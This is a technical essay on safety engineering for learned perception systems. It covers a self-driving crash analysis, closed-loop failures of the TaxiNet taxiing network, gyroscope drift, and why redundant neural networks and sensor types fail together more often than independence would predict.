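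Jha and colleagues blame the flicker partly on how the system combined its sensors, relying first on one and then on another. The NTSB's timeline offers little support for this, because every label after the first came from the lidar. Their other criticism, that the system lacked memory, fits the timeline much better.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through the new version, the system recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also labelled her correctly and included other improvements, so the replay doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the object's history.

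The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that a learned error alone makes a system unsafe. A tracker designed for changing labels could have tolerated these errors. But its designers would have needed to know that labels might change several times in three seconds, and they would not have learned this from the classical fault list.

### When steering chooses the next image

In Tempe, the labels hardly affected what the cameras and lidar recorded next, because the car continued almost straight ahead. When a network's output steers the vehicle, an error changes where the camera takes the next image. The network may then do better or worse than before.

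Researchers have studied this feedback with TaxiNet, a neural network used to guide an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the centreline, and the cycle repeats. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

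A simplified version of the loop, which leaves out the heading, shows when a small error grows. Let d be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the line and d̂ the network's estimate. The controller moves the aircraft sideways at a speed proportional to the estimate:

rate of change of d = −c × d̂

Suppose the network always reads 1 metre too low, so that d̂ = d − 1. The aircraft settles where the estimate is zero, 1 metre to the right of the line, and stays there. A constant bias in the network therefore produces a constant error in position. Now suppose the network also understates the distance by a fraction k, because it sees less of the runway from the side:

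d̂ = (1 − k)d − 1

The aircraft then settles at 1/(1 − k) metres, which is 2 metres if k is 0.5 and 10 metres if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the aircraft keeps moving away from the line. When it does settle, the network's estimate is a steady zero, so smoothing does not change it and a range limit does not reject it.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for such failures in a flight simulator. A Cessna 208B taxied at 5 metres per second, and a run counted as a failure if the aircraft went 10 metres or more from the centreline. They divided the possible distances from the line, positions along the runway and headings into 101 steps each, which gives about a million combinations. For each combination, they generated the camera image and recorded the controller's steering command. They used these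 commands to calculate every starting point from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. They then repeated the calculation with perfect estimates, to separate the network's failures from those that no estimate could have prevented.

The network added failures mainly near the runway's edges. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centre, the image contained little of the runway and the network's errors were unusually large. An aircraft that had drifted outwards so got worse guidance when it needed to turn back. More starting points led to failure on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera was on the right wing and saw less of the runway from that side.

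In one failure, the aircraft started 110 metres along the runway, and the network misidentified a marking at the side as the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same point. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Further along, near the left edge, the result was reversed, and the aircraft succeeded in the morning but left the runway at night because the network could no longer detect the real centreline properly.

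Random testing could easily have missed the marking, since Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 simulated runs to find this failure once. Guessing which features matter would also have been hard. The 2020 team added a tyre mark to its simulated runway, then removed it because the effect on its version of TaxiNet was negligible.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the aircraft can still leave the taxiway when the TaxiNet network's estimates are confined to the safe range. An estimate of 1 metre to the right is within that range, but it makes the controller steer the wrong way if the aircraft is 5 metres to the left.

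Some researchers calculate the probability of failure instead of listing the starting points that lead to it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a few cells and computes the chance that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses 15 cells and sets the limits at 8 metres from the centreline and 35 degrees from its direction. This probability depends heavily on how the model treats successive frames. If the model draws each error at random, the next frame will usually correct a mistake, whereas the network would make the same mistake again with the side marking still in view.

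All these studies used simulated images or simplified models, so their results can't show how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway. They do show that a network's average error on a set of test images is a poor predictor of where it will steer the aircraft, because the aircraft's movements determine which images the network receives.

### A drifting gyroscope

Errors in classical sensors can also take a vehicle steadily off course. Software can calculate an aircraft's heading by adding up a gyroscope's readings. If the gyroscope reads 0.01 degrees per second too high, the heading is wrong by 0.6 degrees after one minute and 6 degrees after ten. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and steering by this gyroscope alone would be 1.6 metres off the centreline after a minute and 10 metres off after about two and a half minutes. Averaging the readings wouldn't prevent this, because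 they are all wrong in the same direction.

The gyroscope's error does not depend on the view, though. It may vary with temperature, but not with the aircraft's position on the runway, the lighting or the surface markings, so it doesn't grow as the aircraft steers towards the edge. An engineer can measure it while the aircraft is parked, when the reading should be zero apart from the Earth's slow rotation, and subtract it from later readings. Measuring TaxiNet's error in a parked aircraft is much less useful, because it gives the error for only one view.

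A gyroscope's heading error grows until an outside measurement corrects it, while the network's error can disappear as soon as the view improves. Engineers can therefore combine the two, using the gyroscope to bridge short camera errors and the camera to correct the gyroscope's slow drift. With the drift above, the heading would be off by only 0.1 degrees after a ten-second camera error. If the camera error lasted for several minutes, a standard filter would gradually shift toward the network's wrong heading and wrongly adjust the gyroscope to match it.

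## Whether redundant units fail together

If a camera error can last for a whole approach, waiting for it to pass won't protect the aircraft. A designer might instead fit three cameras and three computers and let a voter choose among their outputs. Voting makes three ordinary vanes reliable enough for flight control, provided they fail independently.

### Three copies of one network

Suppose three computers run the same landing network with the same weights, each with its own camera. The aircraft is on the centreline, with a low sun on wet tarmac, but the three units place it 5.8, 6.0 and 6.1 metres to the right. A middle-of-three voter outputs 6.0 metres. No two units differ by more than 0.3 metres, so a comparison with a 1-metre threshold passes all three as healthy. Off Perpignan, two sensors agreed on a wrong value because the aircraft had been carelessly washed and then cruised in the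 cold. Here the units agree because they share software, and every aircraft with the same weights has the same flaw, just as all 672 of Waymo's taxis had the same defect.

If the network makes this error on one approach in 100,000, the voter does too, so the two extra units don't make the error any less frequent.

In practice the three cameras capture slightly different images, so the detector might not make the same error on all of them. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to measure how much this helps. They mounted cameras 30 centimetres apart on a car and ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on the images from each. With the centre camera alone, the detector was wrong about 19.4 per cent of objects, counting both missed objects and false ones. With three cameras, it was wrong on all three images for 13.3 per cent.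 If errors at the 19.4 per cent rate had been independent, all three would have been wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. A majority voter would be wrong at least as often as the measured 13.3 per cent, because it fails when only two of the three are wrong.

Copies still protect against broken equipment. A cracked lens, a lost power supply or a flipped bit in memory usually affects one unit and leaves the other two correct. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, tested this in the same simulator by randomly corrupting weights in one or more of three detectors. Their voter accepted an object only if at least two detectors gave it the same label and nearly the same box. The system could tolerate one corrupted detector. The detectors were different sizes of one design, not exact copies, but two intact copies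 would outvote a corrupted one in the same way.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

One apparent remedy is to use three different networks. Engineers proposed the same idea for ordinary software decades ago, with separate teams writing versions of a program and the versions voting. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what to expect from this approach in a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

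Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that teams might write which fail on input x. In other words, θ(x) is the difficulty of that input. If an engineer picks two versions at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no influence on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in service gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

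where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Teams that never speak to each other will therefore still produce versions that tend to fail together, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

The effect can be large. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs defeat half of all versions, and the rest defeat one version in a thousand. The average failure rate is

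0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

or about 0.6 per cent. Independence predicts that two versions will both fail on 0.0036 per cent of inputs. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.25 plus a negligible amount from the easy inputs, or 0.25 per cent, which is about 70 times as high. Once one version has failed, the other fails 42 per cent of the time.

A majority vote among three such versions fails on 0.50 per cent of inputs, barely better than the 0.6 per cent for a single version. Adding more versions doesn't help, because the majority is still as likely to be wrong as right on a hard input. If 60 per cent of versions failed on each hard input, each additional pair of versions would make the vote more likely to fail.

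Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they also made up their examples. In one that they thought reasonable, versions fail on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs, and only a tenth of the versions fail on even the hardest inputs. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of the vote below 10⁻⁹, but under the model it takes 17.

Identical copies are the extreme case of this formula. When every version is the same, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ and the chance that both fail equals the chance that one does. Vanes are near the opposite extreme because their chance of failing hardly depends on the angle they measure, although it jumps in conditions such as icing. Eckhardt and Lee make a similar contrast, noting that hardware designers assume components fail mainly by wearing out separately, not through a shared design fault.

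The result is an average over random pairs, and a particular pair may do much better. Its two versions could even fail on entirely different inputs, but somebody would have to show this for that pair.

### Twenty-seven programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a well-known experiment in which different versions of a program failed together. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

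Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. By chance, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

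Some of the mistakes were natural. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle between them, which is 0 degrees if the point at the vertex is at one end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. In a questionnaire, the students had also named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

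The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and were written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs, and that it didn't show that voting between versions never works. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated what they did. It seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that separate development alone doesn't justify multiplying failure rates, even for software that people write by hand.

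### Different networks, one image

Networks may be more likely to fail together than the students' programs, since developers often train them on the same public images and build them from the same few designs. Nagao and Machida also ran different detectors on the same camera image. Their results for pairs of detectors are enough to calculate each pair's average error rate and how often both detectors would be wrong if their errors were independent.

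| Detectors | Average error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 20.3% | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The first pair are two generations of one design, and they share most of their errors. The last pair had the least overlap of the 21 pairs tested, but they were still wrong together nearly twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Three different detectors were all wrong on 6.8 per cent of objects, and five were all wrong on 4.4 per cent. Three detectors from the YOLO family were all wrong on 13.1 per cent, barely better than one YOLO detector using three cameras.

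A low overlap helps only if the voter can identify which detector is right. Nagao and Machida tested all 35 combinations of three detectors from a set of seven. Under majority voting, no combination scored as high as the best single detector, which scored 0.588 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. More sophisticated ways of combining the outputs might do better, and the tests used only one simulated town.

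*Hidden Clones* (2026) found an even stronger overlap among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Their errors were so correlated that the 17 had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. The error correlation was 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. Answering questions is a different task from finding a runway, so these numbers don't apply to runway detection, but Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some questions are hard for every model.

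### Cameras, lidar and radar

For supporters of the untrusted-sensor view, using different kinds of sensor is a better reply than adding networks, because different sensors fail for different physical reasons. A low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera without affecting radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras as sensitive to glare and sudden changes of light, while lidar loses signal in fog and rain and on surfaces that absorb its laser. Radar is largely unaffected by darkness and works well in bad weather, but its signals can bounce between objects and create ghost targets.

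The mathematics supports this reply up to a point. If θ_A is the difficulty of a scene for camera systems and θ_B its difficulty for radar systems, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, so two channels whose hard scenes differ can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by deliberately different methods, and likewise found that such differences make joint failure less likely.

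How much they help depends on how much their difficult scenes overlap. Suppose that for each channel, as in the earlier example, 1 per cent of scenes each cause half of all systems of that kind to fail.

| Hard scenes the channels share | Both fail | Compared with independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0011% | 0.3 times |
| One in ten | 0.026% | 7 times |
| All | 0.25% | 70 times |

Even a modest overlap between the scenes that are hard for each channel removes most of the benefit that a designer would calculate by multiplying the two failure rates. In this example, the 0.1 per cent of scenes that are hard for both channels account for nearly all the joint failures.

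In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings of real roads, and noted whether each detector found each of 187,544 objects. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
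| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At every distance, the lidar and camera detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their misses were independent. One likely reason is that both sensors sit on the same car, so a van that hides a pedestrian from one usually hides her from the other. Adding the camera still helped. Within 10 metres, it cut the share of objects missed from 15.6 per cent with lidar alone to 5.2 per cent. These rates overstate how often a car would overlook something that mattered, because badly placed boxes counted as misses and some of the missed objects may have been almost completely hidden.

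Joint misses are less than twice as common as independence predicts, but the ratio could be much higher in an aircraft system. When two detectors each miss around half of all objects, the joint miss rate can't be much more than double the independent figure, because it can't exceed the miss rate of the better detector. If each missed one object in 100,000, joint misses could be up to 100,000 times as common as independence predicts, and measurements at high error rates give little indication of where in that range the ratio would fall.

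Combining different sensors also helps more with some tasks than with others. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, considers cameras, lidar and radar a good combination for detecting an obstacle. He thinks classifying the obstacle, which relies most on machine learning, is less suited to this kind of redundancy. Detection may be enough for an aircraft about to land, since the crew should go around whether the obstacle is a truck or another aircraft, but a car that has to distinguish a plastic bag from a child must also classify what it detects.

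### Evidence for independence

A single network falls far short of the safety targets, which makes it tempting to assume that redundant channels fail independently. Lala estimates that to match human drivers in good conditions, a car's perception may miss a danger in no more than about one in 18 million critical decisions, while a miss rate of one in 10,000 is excellent for a network. Two independent channels with that miss rate would both miss a danger in one in 100 million decisions, well within the limit. If the second channel also missed just 1 per cent of the dangers the first missed, both would fail in one in a million decisions, about 18 times the limit.

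Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of multiplication naive. They accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object that nobody can feasibly establish how much more reliable a particular combination is. Testing each channel separately gives no information about joint failures, and testing for joint failures directly would take as impossibly long as testing a single system to the same level of reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had reached the same conclusion at NASA about conventional software, and added that the arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom instead.

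Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reason to expect that redundant units won't fail independently: some situations are hard to interpret by any means. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under the wheels of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any training set would have included such a scene. A different network would not have seen it either, nor would one trained on lidar. They add that such cases don't seem to become rarer as developers work through them, so solving many of them gives little reassurance about the next.

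Some conventional equipment would also fail to meet this demand for proof. Nobody has tested three vanes for ten billion hours to confirm that they fail independently, and the Perpignan crash showed that they don't always do so. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. But they also point out that hardware designers look for shared causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on redundancy alone. An engineer can list what two vanes share, such as a heater supply, a production batch or a place on the fuselage, and make them differ in those respects. But two networks share whatever both failed to learn, which no inspection of the aircraft will reveal.

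The FAA defines a single failure broadly enough that an error shared by three copies of a network would count as one. An error shared by two different networks, or by a camera and a lidar that both rely on learned perception, would probably also count as a single failure unless the applicant found a new kind of evidence that the two were independent.

It is easier to support a smaller claim, such as that a second channel reduces missed obstacles from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A conventional backup would then have to step in a tenth as often. About 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss would support the one-in-10,000 figure with 95 per cent confidence, and developers can collect that many.
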